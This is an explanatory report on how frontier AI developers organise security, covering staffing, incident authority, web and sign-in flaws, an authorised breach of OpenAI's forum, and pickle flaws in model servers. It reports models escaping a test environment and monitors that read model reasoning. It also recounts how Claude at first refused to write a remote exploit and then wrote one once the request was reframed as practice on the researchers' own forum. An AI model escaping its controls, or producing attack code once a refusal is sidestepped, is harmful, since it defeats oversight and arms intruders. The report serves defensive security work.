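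These groups are hard to tell apart by name. Security engineers use "red team" to mean a group that tries to break into the company. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to describe their technical safety research teams. Anthropic's answer included its frontier red team, which studies what models can do. Meta's included a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and an "AI Security Team". The institute also asked for the approximate number of technical staff in these teams, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave one (ten or more). The same set of questions did not cover how many people protect the company's own systems.

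These groups can miss problems that involve more than one of them. Suppose a thief steals the key that a dental supplier's software uses to reach a model, and uses it to write phishing emails. The safeguards team sees a customer breaking the rules and closes the account. The supplier loses its service and learns nothing about the theft, while the thief takes another key from the same place. A detection engineer would ask how the thief got the first key, but she never sees the alert because it goes to the misuse queue.

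AI agents make the boundary harder to draw. In his testimony to Congress, Meserole divided an agent into four layers: the model, the harness (the software built around the model), the environment in which it runs, and the tools it can use. Engineers can set firm limits on the environment and the tools, but the model and the harness are less predictable. This suggests a division of labour in which alignment and safeguards staff make the model behave better, and security staff set limits on the assumption that it will sometimes behave badly. The harness is harder to assign because product engineers usually write it, and nobody may be responsible for its security unless the company names an owner.

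In July 2026 OpenAI found that models had escaped from their test environment. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident. Responding to it may take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training, the late stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents and is now specifying which teams must take part. Other developers can settle this without waiting for a real incident by working through two or three imaginary ones and asking who would lead each response.

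### Who runs security at the large developers

OpenAI began in 2015 and made its first security hire, Matt Knight, in 2020, when it was a small laboratory preparing to launch GPT-3. Knight announced his resignation on 26 January 2026, according to Storyboard18, which gives his title as vice president and chief information security officer (CISO). Dane Stuckey, formerly CISO of the data analytics firm Palantir, had taken a post with the same title at OpenAI in October 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. The two men presumably divided the work, but a customer looking in 2025 for the executive responsible for OpenAI's security would have found both.

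Anthropic began in 2021 and appointed Clinton in April 2023, a month after it first released Claude. He came from Google, where he had most recently led infrastructure security for Chrome, defending it against the patient, well-funded attackers that RAND places in its upper classes. Anthropic later hired Vitaly Gudanets as CISO above him. Hill reports in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Gudanets had spent nearly four years as CISO of Netflix and, before that, more than a decade at Google.

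Clinton, Gudanets and Stuckey had all held senior security posts at large technology companies, and none is an AI researcher who picked up security on the side. This counts against the version of the skills-gap argument that says AI companies' security leaders lack security experience. However, a CISO's career history doesn't show how many engineers the CISO has, which matters more to daily work. The companies also took time to hire specialists. OpenAI's researchers worked for more than four years without a security specialist, and Anthropic's worked for about two years without a CISO, so whoever came later had to change systems and habits that were already in use.

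Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI groups belong to companies with long-established security departments. Google's security and AI groups visibly work together. Heather Adkins, the vice president for security, announced the flaws that the company's AI agent found in the summer of 2025. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it had an AI security team. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. That criticism concerns safety research, so xAI could still employ many security engineers even if it is fair.

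Annual reports are a better source for the listed companies. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring these companies to describe in every annual report how the board oversees cyber risk and which managers are responsible for it. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet have all been subject to it. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October and will join the listed companies if it completes the share sale. The descriptions are written by lawyers and tend to be bland, but they identify the responsible board committee, which an outsider would otherwise have to guess.

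#### To whom should the CISO report?

OpenAI reorganised its safety work in July 2026. The head of safety was reportedly leaving, and an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The change does not concern the security team, but a company deciding who its CISO reports to must also choose whether that executive should run research as well.

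An executive who runs both research and security can build security requirements into a research plan from the first day, and researchers can't get around one boss by going to another. But that executive is also accountable for every delay. A CISO who wants to postpone a training run by two weeks has to persuade the person who promised the board that it would finish in March. If she reports to the chief executive instead, she can make her case to someone who would also be accountable for a stolen model. This arrangement is better for most developers, though it fails if the chief executive never has time to see her.

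A CISO also needs a way to reach the board when management overrules her. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees both subjects. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust helps govern the company, but the founders will probably keep control through a special class of share. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, a CISO at Anthropic has few places to appeal when the founders overrule her.

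### Central teams, embedded engineers, champions and providers

Most companies start with a central team because one expert on isolating programs can serve everyone, the rules are the same throughout the company, and the specialists learn from each other. The drawback is that requests can pile up. Suppose 40 product and research teams each ask for two security reviews a month, and the central team has four reviewers who can each do 15. The backlog grows by 20 requests a month. After six months 120 are waiting, which is two months' work, and by then the product teams have learned to launch before asking for a review.

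Embedding security engineers in the research groups removes much of this delay. An embedded engineer hears that her group wants to share a storage folder with a university, weeks before anyone would have filed a request for review. She also knows the code well enough to suggest something the researchers will accept. But 40 groups would need 40 engineers, so a company can afford to embed them only where the stakes are highest, such as in the groups that run the training cluster and handle the weights. After a year among colleagues with a deadline, an embedded engineer may also start to give the deadline as much weight as they do. It helps if the CISO writes her appraisal and moves her to another group every 18 months or so.

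A cheaper method is to train champions, ordinary engineers who spend part of their week on security. Forty champions who each give it a tenth of their time add up to four full-time people, as many as the central review team has. Champions are good at spotting when a colleague's plan needs expert review, but much less good at doing that review themselves. If a company lets them approve changes, people with two days' training will be approving them. Champions' security time is also the first to be cut when a launch is close, which is when the team has the most to review.

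The remaining option is to rely on another organisation for security. RAND recommends this at SL1, and a small developer could not guard a data centre as well as a large cloud provider does. AI groups inside bigger companies can also rely on their parent company. The Future of Life Institute, for example, describes a two-layer safety strategy at Alibaba Cloud, with one layer handled by the Qwen model team and the other by Alibaba's security team.

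Relying on a cloud provider for security tends to fail where the provider's responsibilities end and the developer's begin. The provider protects the building and the machines, but the developer chooses who can open the storage. If a contractor's account reads a 600-gigabyte file, the provider has no reason to be suspicious, because it doesn't know that the file is the company's main asset. A parent company's security department may miss this too if it wrote its rules for email and office documents, or if it exempted the research laboratory years ago, before the laboratory had anything worth stealing.

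Developers can also hire outsiders for a limited job. OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026 that researchers from the firm Cathedral would work alongside OpenAI's own teams, using its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. Outsiders try things that insiders have stopped thinking of. Once they leave, the company's own engineers have to fix what they found, so a developer with too few engineers learns about more problems than it can fix.

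A developer with a few hundred staff could combine these methods. It would keep identity and detection central, because both need a view of the whole company. It would also put one or two security engineers in the group that handles the weights, train security champions in the product teams, and leave building security to a cloud provider. It should then write down which party monitors each boundary.

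### Whom the developers try to hire

The Stack reported that Anthropic was hiring for incident response, container and virtual machine security, and cloud security architecture around the time it appointed Gudanets. Containers and virtual machines separate programs that share a computer, and an AI developer needs them for its clusters and for any agent that runs code. A bank or a streaming service would also advertise for these three specialisms, which fits Meserole's view that securing frontier AI mostly calls for established practices.

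Job titles can mislead. Anthropic has also advertised for a senior security executive with at least ten years in cybersecurity and experience as a CISO, deputy CISO or equivalent. The duties include working with the sales team, supporting large deals and helping with media and analysts. This person can reassure customers and pass their complaints to the engineers, but won't be monitoring the logs overnight. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed separate fellowships in AI safety and AI security, and it isn't clear from the title alone whether a security fellow helps defend the company or does research.

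Anyone who uses vacancies to judge a developer should therefore sort them by duties before counting them. An advertisement that asks for on-call experience and familiarity with cloud logs is evidence that the company has a detection team, or at least plans to build one. If the advertisement is still up eight months later, the company probably still lacks that engineer. The few Anthropic vacancies above can't show the balance of a whole team.

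The ISC2 survey found that cloud security skills are scarce, and senior jobs in related fields pay well. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was offering $555,000 a year plus equity for a Head of Preparedness. That job concerns the risks that models pose, so the salary doesn't show what security engineers earn, but few hospitals or water companies could compete with an employer that pays on this scale.

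The largest developers can afford to hire more security staff. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has about $131 billion in hand. Eleven incident responders would cost $3.3 million a year, on the generous assumption that each costs $300,000. Time is a more serious limit, since an experienced engineer hired from a bank still needs months to learn how a training cluster works and which odd-looking behaviour is normal there.

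### Covering all 168 hours of the week

Attackers choose when to strike, and many prefer holiday weekends. Keeping one responder on duty at all times takes 168 hours of work a week. A full-time employee on a 40-hour week is available for an average of 32 hours, after allowing for 25 days of holiday, 10 public holidays, 5 days of sickness and 12 days of training a year. Round-the-clock cover therefore takes 5.25 people, which in practice means six, because five would leave eight hours a week uncovered. Keeping two responders on duty takes 336 hours a week, or 10.5 people, which in practice means eleven.

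A second responder makes it much less likely that a serious alert has to wait. Suppose four serious alerts come in each day at random times, and each takes about 45 minutes to deal with. A lone responder is busy for three hours out of 24, so one alert in eight arrives while she is working on another. If attackers with AI tools triple the number of alerts, three in eight arrive while she is busy. With two people on duty at that higher rate, about 6% would have to wait, according to the standard formula for queues. Real alerts are harder to keep up with than in this example, because one intrusion sets off several at once.

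SL3's requirement for a second approval is another reason to keep two people on duty, because a responder working alone at night has nobody to give it. Otherwise, the company must decide in advance which emergency actions one person may take alone.

Meserole told Congress that AI agents can sift large volumes of security data, pick out suspicious patterns and rank the most serious threats. This should let the same six people handle more alerts, but all six are still needed because someone has to be on duty every hour of the week to make decisions.

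For the 250-person developer in the earlier example, eleven responders would be 4.4% of all staff, which it can't justify. It could instead put four engineers on call, each for one week in four, so that they sleep normally unless an alert wakes them. This is much cheaper, but it delays the response by perhaps 15 minutes and wears the engineers out if most of the alerts are false. The company could also pay an outside firm to watch its logs overnight. That firm will notice a strange login, but it can't disconnect a model server unless the contract allows it, and most companies discover this during an incident.

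A company can also easily claim to have a duty roster. The Future of Life Institute asked developers which parts of an emergency response capability they had. Z.ai, which got a D− overall, ticked every item, including a live drill in the past year, a named incident commander and a duty roster covering all hours. OpenAI, which got a C, ticked none of the standard items and wrote a description instead. It has on-call rotations in several functions, and in 2025 it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. The withdrawal is stronger evidence than Z.ai's five ticks, but it shows only that OpenAI can reverse a product change, which is simpler than stopping an intruder.

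### Who can block a launch or halt a training run

A responder who spots an intrusion needs permission to take expensive action. OpenAI now has a rule for part of this problem. Automated monitors read the reasoning and actions of its models during training and testing. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

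Pausing a training run when in doubt is sound, because a needless pause costs far less than an unchecked intrusion. Suppose a run costs $20,000 an hour and a check takes two hours, so a needless pause wastes $40,000. If an unchecked intruder would do $10 million of damage, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 0.4%. A responder who is 99% sure that an alert is false should still stop the run. But ten such pauses a night would cost $146 million a year, and managers would abolish the rule long before the total got that high. Responders will therefore keep the authority to halt runs only if alerts are accurate enough that they don't have to use it constantly.

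OpenAI says in its report that it is still clarifying who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment measures, notify affected outsiders and approve a return to normal. It makes sense to give these powers to different people. The most junior person on duty should be able to stop a job, since calling a superior takes time. Restarting it should require a written explanation of what has changed and approval from someone more senior who is not responsible for the schedule. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models for two weeks from late July and again in September, so even very costly stops are possible.

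Deciding whether to block a launch takes longer and involves more people. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, assesses frontier models and their safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. Leadership can override those recommendations, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

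The argument for giving a security team a veto is that the incentives Nevo described push executives towards launching, and a security chief who can only advise those executives will lose most arguments with them. But the chief executive is accountable for the whole company and can weigh a security flaw against other harms, including the harm of leaving customers on an older and weaker product. A veto can also damage the security team. Engineers who fear a refusal bring their plans late or describe them vaguely, and a CISO who knows that she can refuse perhaps once a year will hold back her veto.

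A workable compromise is to let security block a launch by default and let one named executive overrule the block in writing, with a copy to the board so that no override goes unnoticed. The board should also check periodically how many launches the security team has blocked. If the team has blocked none of the last 60, either the products are unusually good or the reviews have become a formality, and reading three of the reviews is usually enough to tell which.

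The company also has to decide what counts as a launch. In its answers to the institute, OpenAI said that outside safety tests were completed after the model was in broad use inside the company. Once a model is in broad internal use, many employees and automated tools can access it, and it can access company systems. Blocking only the public release comes too late to address the risks of this access, so security staff also need a say before wide internal use.

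Developers have also tied security to longer pauses. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is meant to ensure that suitable safeguards are in place as the company develops and deploys models, and Clinton, according to his profile, promotes the security organisation's work to uphold it. A policy like this can give a CISO leverage, because a missing safeguard becomes a reason to wait. But the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own danger limits, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. With a weaker pledge, the CISO has to persuade the company to wait each time a safeguard is missing.

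The authority to stop a single job is easier to protect, because a company can test it. The security chief can time how long the most junior person on the roster takes to halt a real training run when asked on a Sunday, with no warning to the research group.

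## Securing web applications, sign-in and credentials

The power to halt a training run doesn't help against an intruder who has signed in as an employee, because nobody on duty sees a reason to use it. Such an intruder usually starts with the company's public website, apps, help forum or sign-in page. Product security and identity staff protect these systems, mostly with skills that predate AI companies.

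### From the sign-in page to the data

Authentication means establishing who someone is, and authorisation means deciding what that person may do. Authorisation failures tend to be harder to notice. If a sign-in page accepted any password, somebody would soon notice, but a billing page that shows strangers' invoices looks normal to customers who open only their own. The server therefore has to check permission on every request, ideally in shared code that developers can't leave out of a new page. A tester can look for gaps by recording the requests from Alice's browser and sending them again from Bob's account. Any request that still returns Alice's data reveals a vulnerability, and a program can repeat the test after every release.

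Passwords are weak protection because people type them into convincing fake pages. A passkey, a cryptographic key that usually stays on a phone, laptop or small USB device, works only on the real site. ChatGPT users can now replace their passwords with passkeys or hardware keys, according to OffSeq's *OpenAI Rolls Out Advanced Security for ChatGPT Accounts*. The setting is optional, and OpenAI's support staff can't restore the account of someone who loses every key. A developer can make passkeys compulsory for its own employees because its IT department can identify them in person if they lose their keys.

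After sign-in, the server gives the browser a session token, a long random string that the browser sends with each request so the user doesn't have to sign in again. Anyone who copies the token can use the account without the password or passkey, so tokens should expire. A thief who copies one at a random moment in a 30-day session can use it for 15 days on average, compared with six hours in a 12-hour session. OpenAI shortens sessions for users who choose the passkey setting. For everyone else, a reasonable compromise is to keep sessions long but require a fresh sign-in before anything dangerous, such as connecting a mailbox or downloading every past conversation.

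Customers' data also has to stay separate in places that no customer sees, such as caches, search indexes and model servers. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug in its caching software had shown some users other users' conversation titles. The same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Testing only the web pages could easily have missed the bug, since the error was in how the cache matched answers to requests. A safer design labels each stored item with its owner and checks that label before returning the item.

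Language models make such leaks harder to recognise because they can invent convincing details about people who do not exist. *URGENT*, a write-up of a report to OpenAI's bug bounty, describes a ChatGPT user, Adam Uzonyi, who received detailed information that came from neither his account nor his uploads. The bounty programme rated the report critical. To tell whether such information was leaked or invented, the company has to check it against real customers' records.

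Uploaded files are risky because a stranger controls their contents. To display a photo, the server runs a decoder, a program that turns the compressed file into pixels. A malformed file can make a faulty decoder run the stranger's code. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in libheif* (2026) lists 22 flaws in libheif, a library that decodes the format iPhones use for photos. A careful team accepts few formats and runs decoders in a sandbox with no network connection or keys. AI developers find it difficult to limit formats because customers want to give an assistant any file they have.

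Single sign-on needs limits on what each login can open. When someone signs in to a help forum with her main account, the forum sends her to the company's sign-in server. The server checks who she is and returns a signed statement such as "this is user 5127, for use at the forum". The forum verifies the signature and starts its own session. The mail service must reject that statement, and the sign-in server must not give the forum statements addressed to the mail service. If either safeguard is missing, anyone who takes over the forum can read her mail.

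The keys that programs use to sign in should be stored in a secrets manager, which gives keys to approved programs and logs each request, and never in the code. The team should also replace keys on a schedule, partly so that it knows how to replace them in an emergency. Hackread reported that OpenAI had to replace the certificates that prove its Mac apps are genuine after it downloaded a compromised version of Axios, a popular code library. Users had to update their apps before the old certificates stopped working in May 2026.

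Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a theft, but an automated attack may need only seconds to use one. A flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let an attacker hide commands in a code branch and expose the tokens that Codex used to reach GitHub, the service where many companies store their code. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026), OpenAI learned of the flaw on 16 December 2025, issued a first patch within a week and added further protections by late January. The exposed token expired quickly, but SecurityWeek reports that the BeyondTrust researchers who found the flaw then looked for a way to use the token before it expired. Thieves also target refresh tokens, longer-lived credentials that an app exchanges for new short-lived ones. Hackread describes a malicious Codex add-on, with 27,000 downloads a week, that stole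 them.

### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, whose technology chief had built the Discord exploit, got from an image upload to OpenAI's internal code in less than 72 hours. They published their account in September as *Hacking OpenAI* (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, 2026).

OpenAI's community forum runs on software made and hosted by the company Discourse. Visitors can sign in with their OpenAI accounts, and the researchers suspected that someone who controlled the forum could use that sign-in to gain access beyond it. On 23 July they noticed that the forum handled iPhone photos differently from other images and passed them to the libheif library. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the installed copy, and the model found that it lacked some security fixes. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before without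 marking the change as a security fix.

Opus 4.8 then tried over several sessions to build a reliable exploit but failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and the researchers gave it the same problem. According to *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026), it produced a working exploit in about three hours, though the researchers still had to adapt the exploit to the kind of server the forum used. Claude at first refused to write an attack on a remote server. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the researchers then pointed it at a forum of their own as a practice exercise, and that it broke in within four hours. By 06:00 UTC on 25 July, the researchers had administrator control of OpenAI's forum.

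Because OpenAI's own sign-in system was misconfigured, the researchers could use the forum to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in there, without the victims clicking on anything. The victims included several OpenAI employees. One employee's Codex was connected to OpenAI's code on GitHub, so the researchers instructed it to open a pull request, a proposal to change some code, in the company's main internal repository.

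Jaiswal and colleagues chose a harmless change to a README, a file of introductory notes. They did not read the source code or test how much further they could get, although accounts like these can also be connected to Slack and email. They say they stopped all testing at about 15:30 UTC. OpenAI did not answer Plumb's request for comment, so the public has only the researchers' account of what they did not access.

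They had sent OpenAI a first report that morning, before opening the pull request. About 14 hours later, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side. Discourse had a fix ready on 27 July, along with a sandbox for image processing, and published an advisory the next day. It scored the flaw 8.8 out of 10. Also on 27 July, a post on OpenAI's forum announced that the forum was "back", which suggests it had been offline for the repair. OpenAI later paid the researchers $6,500 for the sign-in flaw, though its rules had put the forum itself off limits. In November it announced it would work with Hacktron to test its connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

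### Did AI make the attack possible?

Much of the press coverage treated the case as a story about AI. Collins (2026), in *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, says that the release of Opus 5 "changed everything". Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, also takes the overnight success as a sign of how quickly AI is advancing. The facts lend real support to this reading, since the same people were looking at the same flaw on both days and only the model changed overnight.

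Trent blames patching and identity design, because a fix for the decoder already existed and OpenAI had let a forum login become a route into its employees' work tools. In his view, the model wrote an exploit, but people chose the target, built the test setup and found the sign-in flaw. He accepts that AI has sharply cut the cost of turning a decoder flaw like this one into a working exploit. Hacktron's wider study of the same image library, which covered several large companies, cost less than $3,000 in model use.

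Removing each cause in turn helps weigh the two readings. Without Opus 5, the attack would have taken longer. The researchers might have needed weeks or a specialist in this kind of flaw, but patient attackers have both. Without the sign-in flaw, they would have controlled a help forum, which is embarrassing and bad for the forum's users but would not by itself have given them access to OpenAI's code. With the sign-in flaw in place, an attacker could have done without the image exploit by, for instance, stealing a forum administrator's password or breaking into another service that used the same sign-in. The attackers' reach is therefore explained by the design failure, which reflects the skills gap, and their speed by the model, which reflects the speed gap.

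Trent is a little hard on OpenAI about patching. Discourse hosted the forum, so OpenAI probably couldn't have updated the decoder itself, and a team that installs only updates marked as security fixes would have skipped this one. But Opus 4.8, which found the missing fixes, is a commercial product that defenders could have used too. A company can ask a model to compare the libraries on its public servers with their latest versions and explain which changes matter for security. It should also assume that an outside supplier's server will sometimes be compromised, and make sure that a login there doesn't give access to anything else.

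### Breaking the chain

The attack had six steps, each of which a different control would have blocked. The costs below are rough estimates for a company that already has a security team.

| Link | Control that would have broken it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| The forum accepts iPhone photos | Switch off formats the forum can do without | An hour's work; some users must convert their photos |
| The decoder lacks a year-old fix | Install current versions of libraries that read uploads | A day a month, and an occasional broken feature |
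| A hijacked decoder can control the server | Run the decoder in a sandbox | A few days' work; slightly slower uploads |
| Control of the forum opens ChatGPT and Codex accounts | Make each login valid for one service only | Several weeks to find and test every connected service |
| Employees use the same accounts on the forum and at work | Give staff separate work accounts that open only from company laptops | A second login, and a laptop for anyone who lacks one |
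| An employee's Codex can reach the internal code | Give the agent its own narrow credential and ask for approval when it starts a task | Days to set up, then daily interruptions |

OpenAI should have started with the fourth link. It controlled the sign-in system, while for the first three links it could mostly only ask Discourse to act. A repair to the sign-in system also protects against the takeover of any connected service, whichever flaw the attacker uses. It is among the more disruptive controls, though, because an old service that nobody remembers may rely on the broad login and stop working after the repair.

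The table omits hardware keys because they protect sign-in, and these attackers took over accounts whose owners had already signed in. Checking the laptop on every request would probably have stopped them, if the company had applied the check to Codex as well as to email.

The last link is the hardest to break completely. Plumb explains that a company can restrict a GitHub app to chosen repositories, give it tokens that expire after an hour, and require a colleague's review before anyone merges a change. But GitHub grants read access to a whole repository, and OpenAI keeps the code for many projects in one, known as a monorepo. A review rule could have kept the researchers' change out of the product, but it wouldn't stop a thief from reading the code. Splitting the repository would help, but it would take months and lose some of the convenience that led engineers to combine it. Erik Avakian,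 a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should start by identifying the credential each agent uses and what it can open. This takes days rather than months.

A company can combine several of these controls. If each one stops an attack four times out of five, an attacker has a 20% chance of getting past one control but only a 0.8% chance of getting past three independent ones. A developer with a small team might start with the sandbox, the single-service login and the separate work accounts, since each would still help if the others failed.

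### Open databases, leaked keys and early publication

Many exposures at AI companies could be found just by looking, without the skill that the Hacktron attack took. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that lacked authentication, the most basic security control, so anyone on the internet could open it. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. A daily scan of a company's internet addresses, run from outside its network, will usually find such a database. An engineer can set up the scan in a day or two.

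In November 2025 Wiz reported that 65% of the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, had leaked working keys or other secrets on GitHub. Some were in old versions of files, deleted copies of projects or employees' personal repositories. GitHub keeps a project's history, so a key deleted from the current version of a file remains in earlier ones and works until the company cancels it. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply. That may be the more worrying result, since companies eventually leak keys and an outsider is often the first to notice. Companies could catch more of these warnings by monitoring an email address for security reports, which costs almost nothing.

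Anthropic made two publishing mistakes in March 2026. It left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model. Days later it published a version of Claude Code, its coding agent, with an extra file from which anyone could recover about 512,000 lines of source code. Anthropic blamed human error for both. No intruder was involved, and Anthropic said the Claude Code release exposed no customer data or credentials, so these mistakes were much less serious than an open database of chats. Automatic safeguards can prevent both kinds of mistake. A content system can keep every new file private until someone publishes it, and a release tool can block any package containing a file that isn't on an approved list.

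### Do AI companies do worse than other software companies?

No published study allows a fair comparison between AI companies and other software companies. Wiz scanned leading AI companies but no matched group of other companies, so its 65% could be unusually high or ordinary. A proper study would pair each AI company with a software company of similar age, size and number of public repositories, then run the same scan on both. If the true rates were 65% and 50%, researchers would need about 170 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, several times the number on Wiz's list.

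Counting incidents doesn't settle the question either, because researchers look hardest at famous targets. Hacktron looked for flaws at frontier developers and found some. It also traced the same image library to Slack, Meta and GitHub's product for large companies, so the weak decoder was a problem for the whole software industry. However, many AI companies are young and have grown very quickly, which gives them less time to find forgotten accounts and old logins. This probably has some effect, but nobody has measured it.

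The consequences of a mistake are easier to compare. Wiz found a leaked token that gave access to about a thousand private models, whereas a similar token at an ordinary software company would typically expose code or customer records. In July, a stolen forum login at OpenAI led to an agent that could open the company's code, while at most companies such a login lets a thief post under someone else's name.

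## Securing training clusters, model servers and the software beneath them

OpenAI's forum and its source code were on separate systems until a shared login connected them. The machines in a training cluster, by contrast, are all connected by design, and developers wrote much of the software assuming that everything on the network could be trusted. So an intruder who controls one machine can often reach the rest, including the storage that holds the weights.

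### From a training job to a customer's answer

A researcher starts a training run by sending a job to the scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines. The job might get 400 machines, each with eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Each machine starts a container, a package with the researcher's program and the libraries it needs. The libraries come from a package mirror, the company's own copy of public code collections. During the run, the machines exchange partial results many times a second. Every hour or so, they save a checkpoint, a file with the current weights, to shared storage. When training ends, an engineer copies the last checkpoint to the model servers, where an inference server (a program such as vLLM, SGLang or NVIDIA's Triton) loads the weights and answers customers' requests. Large models need several machines at once, so model servers also exchange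 messages.

If every job on a training cluster runs under the same account, an intern's experiment can read the flagship model's checkpoints. If the scheduler instead gives each job its own short-lived certificate, the storage system can check which job is making a request. Machines need certificates too, so that a model server accepts messages only from the machines it works with. Network segmentation, which divides the network into zones with few permitted connections between them, limits how far an intruder can move. For example, the model servers could accept requests from the company's website but be unable to open connections to research machines.

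Patching interrupts jobs, but if the engineer restarts the machines just after a checkpoint, the run loses only the time the restart takes. For the training run in the earlier example, a two-hour restart would again cost $40,000, which is reasonable for removing a flaw that lets any job take over its host machine.

With software signing, the build system adds a cryptographic signature to each program that has passed review, and machines run only signed programs. This suits model servers, which run the same few programs for weeks, much better than research machines, where people change their code many times a day. Encrypting the weights protects them if someone steals a disk or gets into the storage system. But the model server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so on ordinary hardware, whoever controls the server can also get the weights. A key service should therefore release the decryption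 key only to machines that can prove their identity and that they are running approved software.

### Why loading a file can run a program

Most AI research uses the programming language Python, whose built-in pickle module can save almost any object in one line of code. Researchers have long used it for datasets, settings and checkpoints. Unlike a plain data format such as JSON, which stores only things like numbers, text and lists, a pickle file also stores instructions for rebuilding the object. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, explains that Python carries out these instructions while it loads the file. The instructions can include calling a function with particular inputs, so an attacker can choose a function that runs operating system commands before the receiving program can examine what it has loaded.

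Filtering pickles offers limited protection. SGLang's filter blocked a list of dangerous functions, but in July 2026 CERT/CC reported that attackers could get around it because the list was incomplete. Listing the few functions that are allowed is safer, and using a format that can't carry instructions is safer still. JSON and msgpack work for messages, and safetensors, which holds only numbers and labels, works for weights.

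### ShadowMQ: one mistake in many model servers

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack passed messages between programs with the ZeroMQ messaging library, and it received them using a function in the library's Python version that unpickles whatever arrives. The connection required no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the server.

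Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024. The Hacker News (2025) reports two severity scores for it, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. A company that rushes patches only for flaws scoring 9 or more might have patched it that day or left it for months, depending on which score its tools displayed.

Oligo then found nearly identical code in other inference servers, because the projects had copied from one another. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both for its Max Server. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and published it in November 2025. By then, the projects had responded very differently.

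| Project | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON (October 2024) |
| vLLM | Relied on a newer engine without the flaw (May 2025) |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that each message comes from a program holding a shared secret (May 2025) |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack (June 2025) |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Left the flaw in place |

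vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the old engine, although Oligo describes vLLM as fixed. According to the official record, the CVE Program's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), they left it alone because the fix was "fairly invasive" and the engine was already off by default. They advised anyone still using it to keep it on a secure network. The flaw was narrower than Meta's. It affected only models split across several machines in a particular way, and it mainly let an intruder who had already taken over the main server of a group spread to the other servers.

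In March 2026 CERT/CC published two more flaws of the same kind in SGLang, both fixed in version 0.5.10. Another followed in July, in a part of SGLang that helps spread certain large models over many machines. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported that there was no patch and that the maintainers had not replied. They had begun moving to msgpack, but pickle was still the default 21 months after Meta had removed it from Llama Stack.

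Oligo attributes the problem to open-source AI projects competing on performance, documentation that rarely warns about functions like this one, and AI coding tools that repeat the common examples, rather than to carelessness. Copying is also often sensible, because fast messaging between GPU machines is hard to write. But the original author may have known that only five trusted machines could reach the connection, and someone copying the code wouldn't learn that from it. Setup instructions can also undo a safe default. SGLang accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but according to the security researchers at Antiproof, every serving example in the official installation guide opens it to the whole network. A researcher who pastes one of these examples gets a working server in a minute and has no reason to check that setting.

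It isn't clear how many companies ShadowMQ put at risk. Oligo, which sells a product that detects such attacks, found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet but could link only some of them to working model servers. SGLang lists xAI, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud among its users, but that doesn't mean any of them left the vulnerable part exposed.

A CVE entry names a particular product, so a scanner that looks for old versions of vLLM won't detect the same unsafe code in another project, or in a file that a researcher copied into the company's own code. The security team should search all the company's code for the unsafe function itself and block new uses of it.

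### Weak walls between jobs

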